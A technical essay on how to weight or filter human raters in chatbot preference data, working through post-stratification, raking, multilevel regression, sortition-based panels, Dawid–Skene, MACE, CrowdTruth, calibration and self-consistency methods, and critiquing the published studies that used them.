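In the ten-rater pool, recruitment is over and group B has two raters instead of four. The post-stratification weights of 0.75 for A and 2 for B turned the tied comparison into a win for Y, by 6.25 to 3.75. Despite that margin, X would have won by 5.75 to 4.25 if just one of the B raters had chosen it.

Kish's formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision, puts a figure on this fragility:

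$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(8\times 0.75 + 2\times 2)^2}{8\times 0.75^2 + 2\times 2^2} = \frac{100}{12.5} = 8$$

The weighted pool of ten is about as precise as eight equally weighted raters. This is approximate because the formula treats answers as equally variable in both groups. Precision falls quickly as the pool gets more skewed. With nine A raters and one B rater, the weights would be 0.67 and 4, and the effective sample size would be 5.

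In return, weighting removes bias. Let $s_B$ be group B's share of the pool, $P_B$ its share of the population, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ the shares of each group that prefer some response. With two groups, the unweighted average misses the population's average by

$$\text{bias} = (s_B - P_B)(m_B - m_A)$$

For response X in the tied comparison, the bias is (0.2 − 0.4)(0 − 0.625) = 0.125, which is the gap between the unweighted soft label of 0.5 and the weighted one of 0.375. Because the bias is a product, it is zero whenever the groups agree or the pool has the right shares.

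In the ten-rater pool, the groups share an answer on 80 comparisons and hold opposite answers on 20. On the 80, there is no bias to remove, so weighting only makes the soft label noisier and raises its expected squared error by a quarter. On the 20, the unweighted soft label is off by 16 percentage points on average, and weighting cuts the expected squared error by about two-thirds.

On those 20 comparisons, the same weights make the soft label more accurate but the hard label less accurate. Since 58% of the population would give A's answer, a developer who wants the majority's choice should get A's answer every time. An unweighted vote picks B's answer less than 1% of the time, but the weighted vote picks it about 15% of the time, because weighting brings the expected result close to 50% and relies more heavily on two raters. Weighting hurts the hard label here because the pool has too many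 people from the majority group. If the pool had too many people from the smaller group instead, weighting would help the hard label as well.

### Several traits at once

Post-stratifying on several traits requires knowing what share of the population has each combination of traits. Three age bands, two genders, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations make 72 combinations, and many would contain one rater or none. Developers also often know only the shares for each trait separately, such as the share of women or the share of people over 55.

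Raking works from those totals alone. It adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle because each adjustment disturbs the previous ones. Take a pool of 100 raters with too many women and too many younger people, where the target is half women and half younger people:

| | Raters in pool | After matching gender | After matching age | After many cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
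| Younger women | 40 | 33.3 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| Younger men | 20 | 25.0 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Older women | 20 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 20.7 |
| Older men | 20 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 |

Matching gender multiplies every woman's weight by 50/60 and every man's by 50/40. Younger people then make up 58.3% of the total weight, so the next step multiplies their weights by 50/58.3, and the adjustments repeat until both totals match the population. The combinations of age and gender may still be wrong, because raking preserves the pool's own link between the two and matching the totals can't correct it. If each of the four groups is really a quarter of the population, younger women still count for too much.

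In *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, Soler used raking on five subgroups of the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. Men were 53% of the survey's blood donors but 46% of actual donors, so the first adjustment multiplied their weights by 0.87. Soler repeated the cycle of adjustments until every share was within 0.2% of its target, and capped weights at five times the average. Such a cap limits how much one person can sway the result, but leaves some bias in place.

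Weighting changed some estimates much more than others. Among blood donors, the share voting Democratic for president moved from 49% to 48%, even though the sample's gender balance had been clearly wrong. Among federal employees, it moved from 48% to 57%. These changes show how sensitive the estimates are to the weights, but establishing whether the weighted estimates are more accurate would require an independent record of how the groups voted.

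### Groups with very few raters

Raking can match the population totals even when a group's estimated opinion depends on only two raters. To handle small groups, a developer can use multilevel regression with post-stratification, which fits a statistical model that predicts answers from raters' traits. The model pulls each group's estimate toward the overall average, more strongly when the group has less data. The developer then averages the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the population.

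Suppose the pull in the tied comparison is equivalent to adding four imaginary raters to each group, two for X and two for Y. Group A's estimated support for Y rises from 3/8 to 5/12, or 42%, and group B's falls from 2/2 to 4/6, or 67%. The population estimate is then 0.6 × 42% + 0.4 × 67% ≈ 52% for Y, compared with 62.5% under plain post-stratification. Y still wins, but only narrowly, which seems fairer given that group B has only two raters.

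The data determine how strongly the model pulls each group's estimate toward everyone else's. If the groups have usually agreed on other comparisons, the model treats a surprising result from two raters as mostly chance. That is sensible on average, but it is bad for a small group that really does disagree on a particular question, because its estimate will be too close to everyone else's until it has enough raters.

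Petrova and colleagues applied this approach to comparisons between chatbots. Their 23,404 participants each sent the same messages to two anonymous models and then picked the better one or declared a tie. The analysis extends the Bradley–Terry model, so that the advantage of model $i$ over model $j$ for a given rater is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j)$$

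where $\theta$ is a model's overall skill and $\Delta u$ adds up adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are proportional to $e^{\eta}$, a constant and $e^{-\eta}$. To get a ranking for the whole population, the researchers replaced the individual adjustments with their census-weighted averages. Because the three adjustments simply add up, the census totals for each trait are enough. The price is that the analysis can't represent a taste found only in one combination, such as younger conservatives.

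Rankings of the 28 chatbots varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. A pool matched on ethnicity and politics but not age would have missed the largest of these differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a shift of two or three places can come from a very small difference in how much people liked them.

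### Copying votes instead of weighting them

One workaround for training software that doesn't accept weights is to copy the votes of underrepresented groups, which has the same effect on training. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues turned this into a procedure called Population-Aligned Instance Replication. They compute post-stratification weights, multiply them by a constant, round to whole numbers, and copy each label until it appears that many times. The result is a pseudo-population whose group shares roughly match those of the target population.

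The constant matters because the weights are rounded. In the ten-rater pool, rounding 0.75 and 2 directly gives 1 and 2, so group B has four votes out of 12, or 33% instead of 40%. Multiplying by four first gives 3 and 8, which produces the right shares in 40 records. Those records still contain the opinions of only ten people, and the effective sample size is still 8.

Eckman and colleagues tested the procedure with simulated raters. They started with 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled as offensive or not and as hate speech or not, and used 12 people's labels for each tweet. They then simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of rater. Type A was less likely than the original raters to call a tweet offensive, by $\beta$ (between 5 and 30 percentage points), and type B was more likely by the same amount. The first training set had labels from six raters of each type.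 Two others were skewed, one with six A raters and three B raters and the other with nine and three. The fourth was the six-and-three set with one extra copy of every B label. The researchers trained a text classifier, RoBERTa, five times on each set.

For offensive language, the classifiers trained on copied labels matched the original raters' average rate of offensive labels about as well as those trained on the balanced set, whatever the value of $\beta$. With the skewed sets, the error grew with the difference between the two types, as the bias formula predicts. Type A has two-thirds of the votes instead of half, and the types differ by $2\beta$, so the expected error is $\beta/3$, or 10 percentage points at the largest $\beta$. Since the researchers built the group difference into the simulation, the result mainly confirms that the correction still works after training.

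The gain was also narrower than it first appeared. The measure compares the classifier's average prediction over all the test tweets with the raters' average, so an overestimate on one tweet cancels an underestimate on another. Eckman and colleagues first described it as a tweet-by-tweet error and corrected this after another researcher noticed the mistake. The true tweet-by-tweet error followed the pattern of the F1 score, a measure of yes-or-no accuracy, which hardly differed between the training sets.

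This matters more for preference data than for ratings of offensive tweets. Getting the overall rate of offensive posts right might be a reasonable goal for a moderation system. But when the two responses in a comparison are shown in random order, about 50% of choices go to the first response whoever the raters are, so there is no overall rate to correct. Weighting preference data is useful only if it improves predictions for particular kinds of comparison.

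Results were weaker for hate speech, a label few raters had applied. Copying brought no clear improvement across all the tweets, but it did seem to help on those where 40% to 60% of the original raters had said yes. This fits the general point that weights matter most when votes are close.

### Training on a panel chosen by lottery

Sana and colleagues brought quotas into chatbot training with Democratic Preference Optimization, or DemPO. It uses the selection algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues developed for citizens' assemblies. The developer sets quotas, and the algorithm assigns probabilities to various panels that satisfy all of them. It sets these probabilities to maximize the lowest chance of selection among the raters, then the next lowest, and so on.

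A developer can use this lottery in two ways. The Hard Panel scheme draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. The Soft Panel scheme keeps the whole pool and weights each rater by $\pi_i$, their chance of selection. Both schemes divide each rater's weight by the number of comparisons that rater supplied.

DemPO weights people by their chance of being picked from the pool for a balanced panel, which is high for underrepresented people. The survey rule divides by the chance of entering the pool, which is low for them, so both methods give them more weight. In the ten-rater pool, a balanced panel of five needs three A raters and two B raters. Both B raters are certain to be picked and each A rater has a 3/8 chance, so B raters get a weight of 1 and A raters get 0.375. The ratio is 2.67, the same as in post-stratification.

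The experiment used PRISM and set quotas on seven traits to match US adults. The algorithm selected a panel of 145 from the 1,394 raters with usable comparisons, and every group's share was within 4.4 percentage points of its target. Sana and colleagues then used DPO to train versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models on four selections of data, including US-Rep, the census-matched US sample that came with PRISM.

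For the test, they needed a record of public opinion that didn't come from PRISM's raters. They used a 75-clause constitution, a list of principles for a chatbot, from an earlier project in which about 1,000 broadly representative US adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all. It then ranked the answers from the four trained models and the untrained original, five times per question and in a new random order each time. The results for the version with 8 billion parameters were as follows.

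| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average number of the other four models ranked below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the full-pool model 61.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 60.2% to 63.4%), and the Soft Panel model beat the full-pool model 52.0% of the time (50.6% to 53.4%). The five models ranked in the same order at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the Soft Panel model's lead over the full-pool model grew with model size.

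### What the panel results can and cannot establish

Sana and colleagues' own mathematics makes the Hard Panel's lead hard to credit to representativeness. Let $S$ be the panel drawn, $k$ its size and $L_i$ the average loss on rater $i$'s comparisons. Each rater is in $S$ with probability $\pi_i$, and these probabilities add up to $k$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i = \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}$$

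The Hard objective equals the Soft objective when averaged over all the panels the lottery could produce. Both represent the same mixture of groups, but one beat the full pool by a wide margin and the other barely beat it.

If anything, the Soft Panel should do better, because it draws on more people. No rater's chance of selection exceeds 1, so $\sum_i \pi_i^2$ can't exceed $\sum_i \pi_i = 145$, and the Soft Panel's effective sample size by Kish's formula is at least 145. In the ten-rater pool, the Soft weights have an effective sample size of 8, compared with five people on a Hard Panel.

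One possible explanation is chance in which raters were drawn. On the tied comparison, a Hard Panel of five gives X 37.5% of the vote on average, but X wins outright on 18% of panels. Sana and colleagues trained on a single draw, and their confidence intervals reflect variation between questions, not between panels. Another draw of 145 raters might have produced better or worse results.

Repetition of the training data may also have affected the results. Every model received 3,538 training updates, which is two passes through the full pool but about 20 through the Hard Panel's much smaller dataset. At all three model sizes, both models trained on small datasets beat both models trained on the whole pool, as one would expect if repetition helped. Sana and colleagues partly checked this by retraining the Hard Panel and US-Rep models with fewer updates, so that their parameters changed about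 as much as those of the other models. The order stayed the same with slightly smaller gaps, but the Hard Panel model still made about 12 passes through its data. The five-model comparison had no control trained on 145 raters drawn at random, without quotas, which would separate the effect of a small dataset from the effect of a balanced one.

Another problem is that Sana and colleagues let raters from any country fill quotas that described US adults, so that they would have enough people to choose from. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were based in the US, and 27 were in the UK. US-Rep, made up of raters PRISM had recruited as a US sample, lost to the Hard Panel 57.6% to 42.4% on a test built from US opinion. One would expect the reverse if resemblance to the American public were driving the scores. Sana and colleagues suggest that the lottery covers rare combinations of traits better.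 That could help explain why the Hard Panel beat US-Rep, but it can't explain the gap between the Hard and Soft Panels, which share a lottery.

The judge was also a language model, GPT-5.2. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well with one another, but this doesn't show that the people who wrote the constitution would have ranked the answers the same way. A judge may also reward general fluency, which differs between models for reasons unrelated to whose preferences they learned. The longer answer won only 53.7% of the time, so length alone can't explain the Hard Panel's 61.8%. It could explain the Soft Panel's 52.0% only if that model's answers were longer in roughly three-quarters of the comparisons.

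The comparison between the Soft Panel and the full pool is the cleanest evidence for demographic weighting here, because both models were trained on the same data. However, some of the 2-point advantage may come from dividing by $N_i$.

*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a later version for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, makes more cautious claims. It adds a second preference dataset and reports that the benefit depends on the dataset. The Hard Panel remains strongest on PRISM, where it discarded 90% of the comparisons. The Soft Panel is more competitive when choosing a panel would mean discarding a lot of higher-quality data. A developer whose best raters mostly come from overrepresented groups would therefore lose more good data by using a Hard Panel.

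### When weighting changes the answer

According to the bias formula, bias arises only when the pool is skewed and the groups differ. Skewed pools are common, so the size of the group differences usually determines whether weighting is worthwhile. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which used PRISM and simulated raters, likewise found that a jury's make-up could change the outcome substantially, particularly when the jurors' preferences varied.

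Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured how much a group's ratings can change a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. They then trained separate models on equal amounts of data from contrasting groups. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was 4.7 points. On toxicity, the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings was 3.4 points.

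These are differences between pools made up entirely of one group or the other, and weighting usually changes a pool's makeup much less. If the effect is proportional to a group's share, raising that share from 20% to 40% would move the model's score by about one point at most. The prompts were also about gender, where one might expect these groups to differ more than on a topic like cooking.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of group differences. It treats each judgement as the sum of three parts: how people in general see the text, how the rater's demographic profile shifts that view, and a remainder specific to the individual. In three datasets of offensiveness ratings, the demographic trait that mattered most explained only 6.2%, 2.6% and 1.7% of the variation between people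 judging the same text. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

Despite those figures, demographic weighting can matter, because a large gap between groups can account for only a small share of the variation. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 62% of one but only 38% of the other find a post offensive. Knowing someone's group explains only about 6% of the variation, because opinion is also divided within each group. Yet a pool of raters drawn 80% from the first group would put the overall share at 57%, when the true figure is 50%.

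Whether that error matters depends on the number of raters. With ten, chance typically moves the result by about 15 points, so a bias of 7 would go unnoticed. With 1,000, chance moves it by about 1.5 points, but the bias is still 7. Below roughly 25 raters in this example, weighting adds more noise than the bias it removes. In a preference dataset, the relevant number of raters is larger than the number who judged any one comparison, because training combines judgements of similar prompts. It is still a count of people rather than comparisons, since 1,000 comparisons from one member of a small group can't show what the rest of the group thinks.

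Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave language models information about raters' demographics. The information made almost no difference to how accurately the models predicted individual ratings. Across all the raters of a text, however, it reduced the average squared error from 0.191 to 0.128 when the models also reasoned about the details. Averaging over many people cancels out individual quirks but not differences between groups.

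Part of this gain probably has little to do with which groups disagree. Without demographic details, the models predicted that 37% of the texts would offend fewer than 10% of people, while the true figure was 17%. With the details and the added reasoning, the predicted figure fell to 26%. Details about a particular person may have led the models to predict more varied reactions in general. The experiment tested predictions rather than reweighted training data, so it supports the idea that groups differ systematically but doesn't measure how much weighting would help.

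Weighting reduces bias only if the traits used are related to the answers. Eckman and colleagues recommend using social science research to find traits that influence both who becomes a rater and how they judge. Even with good traits, post-stratification treats the raters in each group as typical of it. A 60-year-old who earns money rating chatbots online may be more comfortable with technology than most people of that age, and giving that rater a weight of 2 would then count an unusual opinion twice.

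## Weighting raters by accuracy, agreement or calibration

The log-odds rule requires each rater's accuracy, which no preference dataset contains, so developers have to estimate it. They can test raters on questions with known answers, compare raters with one another, check raters' stated confidence against outcomes, or ask the same question twice. These estimates can differ widely. For example, if everyone in a pool makes the same mistake every time, agreement and self-consistency are both perfect even though the raters are wrong.

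### Gold items and the people who write them

The developer mixes a few gold items, which have known correct answers, into each rater's ordinary work and estimates the rater's competence from the share they get right. This is the most direct method for drug doses or arithmetic.

The estimate of a rater's competence is rough unless there are many gold items. A rater who gets 16 out of 20 right has an estimated competence of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 92%, which corresponds to a log-odds weight between 0.3 and 2.4. With 160 right out of 200, the weight could still be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.7.

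Gold items also tend to be easy. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) describes them as unambiguous cases. An item with one obviously broken response tests whether a rater was paying attention, but it is a poor test of whether they can choose between two competent answers.

When no fact settles the question, a rater's score depends on who wrote the answer key. If a company's staff decide that the gentle reply is correct, a rater who prefers blunt replies fails the test. The score then measures only how well the rater matches the company's standard.

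Differences in taste also make it hard to check raters against an expert. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat a careful rater's choice as a random draw from the population's preferences and a careless rater's as a coin flip. If 70% of people prefer response X, a careful rater and a careful expert will agree only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, compared with 50% for a coin-flipper and the expert. If every comparison had this 70–30 split, a developer would need over 300 expert checks per rater to catch 90% of coin-flippers while wrongly flagging only 5% of careful raters.

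### Agreement with the other raters

Developers without gold items often use agreement scores instead. In the simplest version, which Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022) describe in *CROWDLAB*, a rater's score is the share of their labels that match the majority's. The calculation leaves out items that only one person labelled, so it can't be used on HH or PRISM.

Another version scores each rater by their average rate of agreement with each of the others. In the ten-rater pool, every A rater scores 79% and every B rater 71%, because an A rater has seven others in their group to agree with and a B rater has one. With these scores as weights, X wins the tied comparison by 3.96 to 3.79.

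Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often they agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each kept their overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Averaging a rater's kappa with everyone else gives another agreement score. When the two responses appear in random order, $p_e$ is about 0.5, so kappa is just $2p_o - 1$. It ranks raters in the same order as raw agreement but stretches the gaps. The A raters now score 0.58 and the B raters 0.41.

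Kappa can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose two raters each mark 95% of responses as safe and agree on 90% of all responses. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so their kappa is slightly negative. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, found this problem in a task about word meanings where nearly everyone was right. Raters' average kappa correlated only 0.13 with their true accuracy, compared with 0.81 for raw agreement.

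They also raise a more basic objection to removing raters with low scores. Dropping the biggest outlier always improves the pool's agreement, even if that person's work was good, so the process has no natural stopping point until only one rater remains.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm by hand

A developer needs the correct answers to measure raters' accuracy, but inferring those answers from votes is easier if the developer already knows which raters are accurate. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where the true value may never be available. Their algorithm estimates the answers, scores the raters against those estimates, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats.

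Each rater gets a confusion matrix, a table of how likely they are to give each label for each possible true label, such as "harmful" or "safe". Unlike a single competence score, this table can describe a rater who flags everything.

In this invented example, four raters have labelled five chatbot responses. The last three columns show the estimated probability that each response is harmful.

| Response | K | L | M | N | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
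|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | harmful | safe | harmful | harmful | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | harmful | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 4 | safe | safe | safe | harmful | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 5 | safe | harmful | safe | harmful | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

**Guess the labels.** The starting guess is the share of raters who said "harmful". Response 5 is a tie.

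We estimate each rater's confusion matrix from the starting guesses, which add up to 2.75 harmful responses and 2.25 safe ones. K flagged responses 1 and 2, which account for 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 of the harmful total, so K's estimated chance of flagging a harmful response is 1.75/2.75 = 0.64. They also account for 0.25 of the safe total, so K's estimated chance of flagging a safe response is 0.25/2.25 = 0.11. M gave the same labels and gets the same figures. L's are 0.55 and 0.22. N flagged everything, so both of N's are 1.

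**Update the labels.** On response 5, K and M said "safe" while L and N said "harmful". Multiplying the raters' probabilities together gives

$$P(\text{votes}\mid\text{harmful}) = 0.364 \times 0.545 \times 0.364 \times 1 \approx 0.072$$

$$P(\text{votes}\mid\text{safe}) = 0.889 \times 0.222 \times 0.889 \times 1 \approx 0.176$$

Multiplying these by the estimated shares of harmful and safe responses, 0.55 and 0.45, gives 0.040 and 0.079. The new probability that response 5 is harmful is 0.040/(0.040 + 0.079), or about 0.33.

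N's vote has no effect because it contributes a factor of 1 to both lines. The algorithm inferred without gold items that N's labels carry no information. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) takes the logarithm of this calculation to get a weighted vote like the log-odds rule, except that a rater's weight can depend on which label they gave.

The second round is less reassuring because response 5's estimate drops to 0.09 without any new evidence. Once the response counts as probably safe, L looks less accurate and K and M look more accurate, which makes the response look safer still. The rounds continue until the estimates barely change.

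Much of that confidence comes from the algorithm's assumption, which the log-odds rule shares, that raters err independently. The algorithm counts K and M as two separate sources of evidence even though they agree on everything.

The algorithm also can't distinguish a pool that is usually right from one that is usually wrong. Reversing every estimated answer and changing the confusion matrices to match gives an equally good fit to the votes, with K, L and M all worse than chance. Starting from the vote shares steers the algorithm away from this reversed solution, but it amounts to assuming that most raters are usually right, which would be false if they shared a prejudice.

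### MACE and CrowdTruth

Hovy and colleagues' MACE method models raters more simply. On each item, a rater either reports the correct label, with probability $\theta$, or ignores the item and picks a label out of habit, such as always choosing the first option. MACE estimates $\theta$ and each rater's habits from the labels alone. A rater with $\theta = 0.6$ who otherwise picks between two labels at random is right 80% of the time, so $\theta$ is not the same as competence in the log-odds rule.

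Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks that already had expert answers. The best version's scores correlated with raters' true accuracy at about 0.9 in every task, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for raw agreement. The labels improved less. MACE got 93%, 94% and 99% of them right in the three tasks, compared with 90%, 93% and 99% for majority voting.

MACE cannot represent sincere disagreement, because it assumes that anyone who tries will find the correct label. The researchers accept that this assumption is unrealistic but use it to keep the model simple. If a rater thinks carefully and chooses Y on a comparison where MACE infers that X is correct, the model can only treat the choice as one made without trying.

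MACE is designed to give low-scoring raters less weight without discarding anyone. But because it scores each rater, it is easy to exclude the lowest scorers, and Fleisig and colleagues cite a dataset whose creators removed raters whose scores fell below a cut-off.

Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, point out that raters may disagree because an item is unclear or because the labels are badly defined. Their method therefore scores raters, items and labels together. It sets every score to 1, then recalculates them in turn until they settle. Disagreeing with others about an unclear item lowers a rater's score less than disagreeing about a clear one.

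The worker quality score is still an agreement score. It multiplies a rater's average similarity to each other rater by their similarity to everyone else's combined answer, which sharply lowers the scores of dissenters. Suppose ten raters split seven to three for X over Y on a single comparison. Before any adjustment for quality, someone who chose X has an average similarity of 0.67 to the other raters and 0.89 to their combined vote, for a score of 0.60. Someone who chose Y has similarities of 0.22 and 0.27, for a score of 0.06. Average similarity alone would give the X voter three times the weight of the Y voter, but CrowdTruth gives them about ten times as much. Over many items, the gap shrinks if different people dissent each time and persists if the same people always do.

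### Calibration and Cooke's classical model

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, uses it to weight experts in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology.

Each expert gives three numbers for an unknown quantity: one they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. They do the same for a set of seed questions, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. With $N$ seed questions, expected shares $p_k$ and observed shares $s_k$, the mismatch is

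$$2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \log\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert whose counts are 1, 10, 8 and 1 scores about 0.97. An overconfident expert whose ranges are too narrow might have counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 and would score about 0.0001.

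Cooke then multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. Information scores differ far less between experts than calibration scores do, so one or two well-calibrated experts can get nearly all the weight.

Performance weighting seems to beat equal weighting, though by less than early results suggested. Clemen (2008) objected that researchers were judging the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore analysed 33 studies by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when tested on the questions used to set them, and in 26 when tested on held-out questions. The performance-weighted estimates were more informative than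 the equal-weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. Cooke developed the method and helped run this test of it, but the test is fairly demanding.

Seed questions are rarely available for preference judgements. If someone says they are 90% sure that they prefer the gentle reply, no later event will show whether they were right. MultiPref records how confident its raters felt, but without outcomes a developer can't tell a well-calibrated rater from an overconfident one.

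A developer can weight raters by calibration if it asks them to predict something measurable, such as whether a piece of code will run or what share of US adults would choose a given option. A survey could measure that share.

### Raters who contradict themselves

One rater in PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues report this and many less dramatic examples in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They also used PluriHarms, a dataset for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of these prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to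 another.

Checking for self-consistency suits preference data because it needs neither a correct answer nor other raters. It can also take far fewer checks than comparing raters with experts. If careful raters repeat their own choice 90% of the time, about ten repeated comparisons separate them from raters who choose at random as reliably as the 300 expert checks did. In the ten-rater pool, everyone is equally consistent, so these weights would not break the tie between X and Y.

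Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Repeats measure only consistency, so they can't identify a rater who marks everything as safe or one who consistently interprets "helpful" differently from how the developer intended.

The study claims that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix gives smaller numbers. The researchers split the raters at the median consistency score, repeatedly drew five raters at a time, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, using only the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). The 18.6% figure seems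 to be the sum of the two, but only the 11% measures the effect of removing the less consistent raters.

Even that figure is hard to interpret. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Li and colleagues couldn't test directly whether raters contradicted themselves. They instead measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme such as self-harm, relative to the variation across random sets of prompts. But they had deliberately written prompts at different levels of harm. A careful rater who gave 10 to a question about warning signs of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods would therefore seem less consistent than someone who gave 90 to anything that mentioned self-harm.

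This might help explain why the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering by this score could therefore make a chatbot refuse more requests, whether or not it removes careless work.

The number of changed labels also depends on the prompts. Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of theirs to fall in the middle three of 11 harm levels, where a small shift in the raters can reverse a majority. The analysis doesn't include a comparison with a randomly chosen half of the raters, so it doesn't show how many of the 17 labels would have changed anyway.

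### Filtering by agreement in public datasets

Some public preference datasets have already been filtered by rater agreement. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia collected up to five ratings per response, kept the three that agreed most closely and averaged them. It also dropped responses on which raters were still too far apart. If the ratings were 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, the published score would be 4, although the average of all five is 2.8. Nvidia later released the individual ratings separately, so researchers can undo this step.

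Anthropic's team didn't filter the raters behind HH by agreement, even though its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time.

### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's algorithm to chatbot training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), allows three true labels for each comparison: the first response is better, the second is better, or they are tied. RGPO drops the comparisons that the algorithm labels as ties and trains on the rest, using the inferred winners.

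RGPO also gives each remaining comparison a weight based on how strongly the reliable raters agree. If $P$ is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one response, leaving out votes for a tie, the weight is

$$\tilde s = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(1-H)+1\big), \qquad H = -P\log_2 P-(1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

A unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split among equally reliable raters gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.5. These weights differ fairly little, so dropping the ties is a more drastic step than the weighting.

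The main test used MultiPref, with 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters (*Diverging Preferences* counted 189). Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with ordinary DPO and with RGPO, then ran Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts against those of an early GPT-4. RGPO raised the win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. Across two datasets, two base models and three training methods, it improved the Arena-Hard score in 10 of 12 cases. One exception was DPO on MultiPref with Qwen2.5-7B, where the score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

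RGPO more than doubled the share of MultiPref comparisons treated as ties, from 12.3% to 29.0%. Since neither method trains on ties, RGPO used about a fifth fewer comparisons. Some of its gain may come from leaving out close votes, which doesn't require knowing who is reliable. Dropping the comparisons raters felt least confident about raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's. No experiment dropped the same number of comparisons purely because the vote was close.

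The results on HelpSteer2 point the same way. Its public data doesn't identify raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first rating listed for each response as one rater's work, the second as another's, and so on, giving six "raters". Each reliability score therefore describes a position in the list and may combine ratings from many people. DPO's Arena-Hard score with Llama still rose from 35.0% to 36.7%, and the share of ties rose from 11.7% to 31.9%. The researchers think the positions reflect real differences in how people rated, but the gain could also come from dropping contested comparisons, regardless of which raters are trusted.

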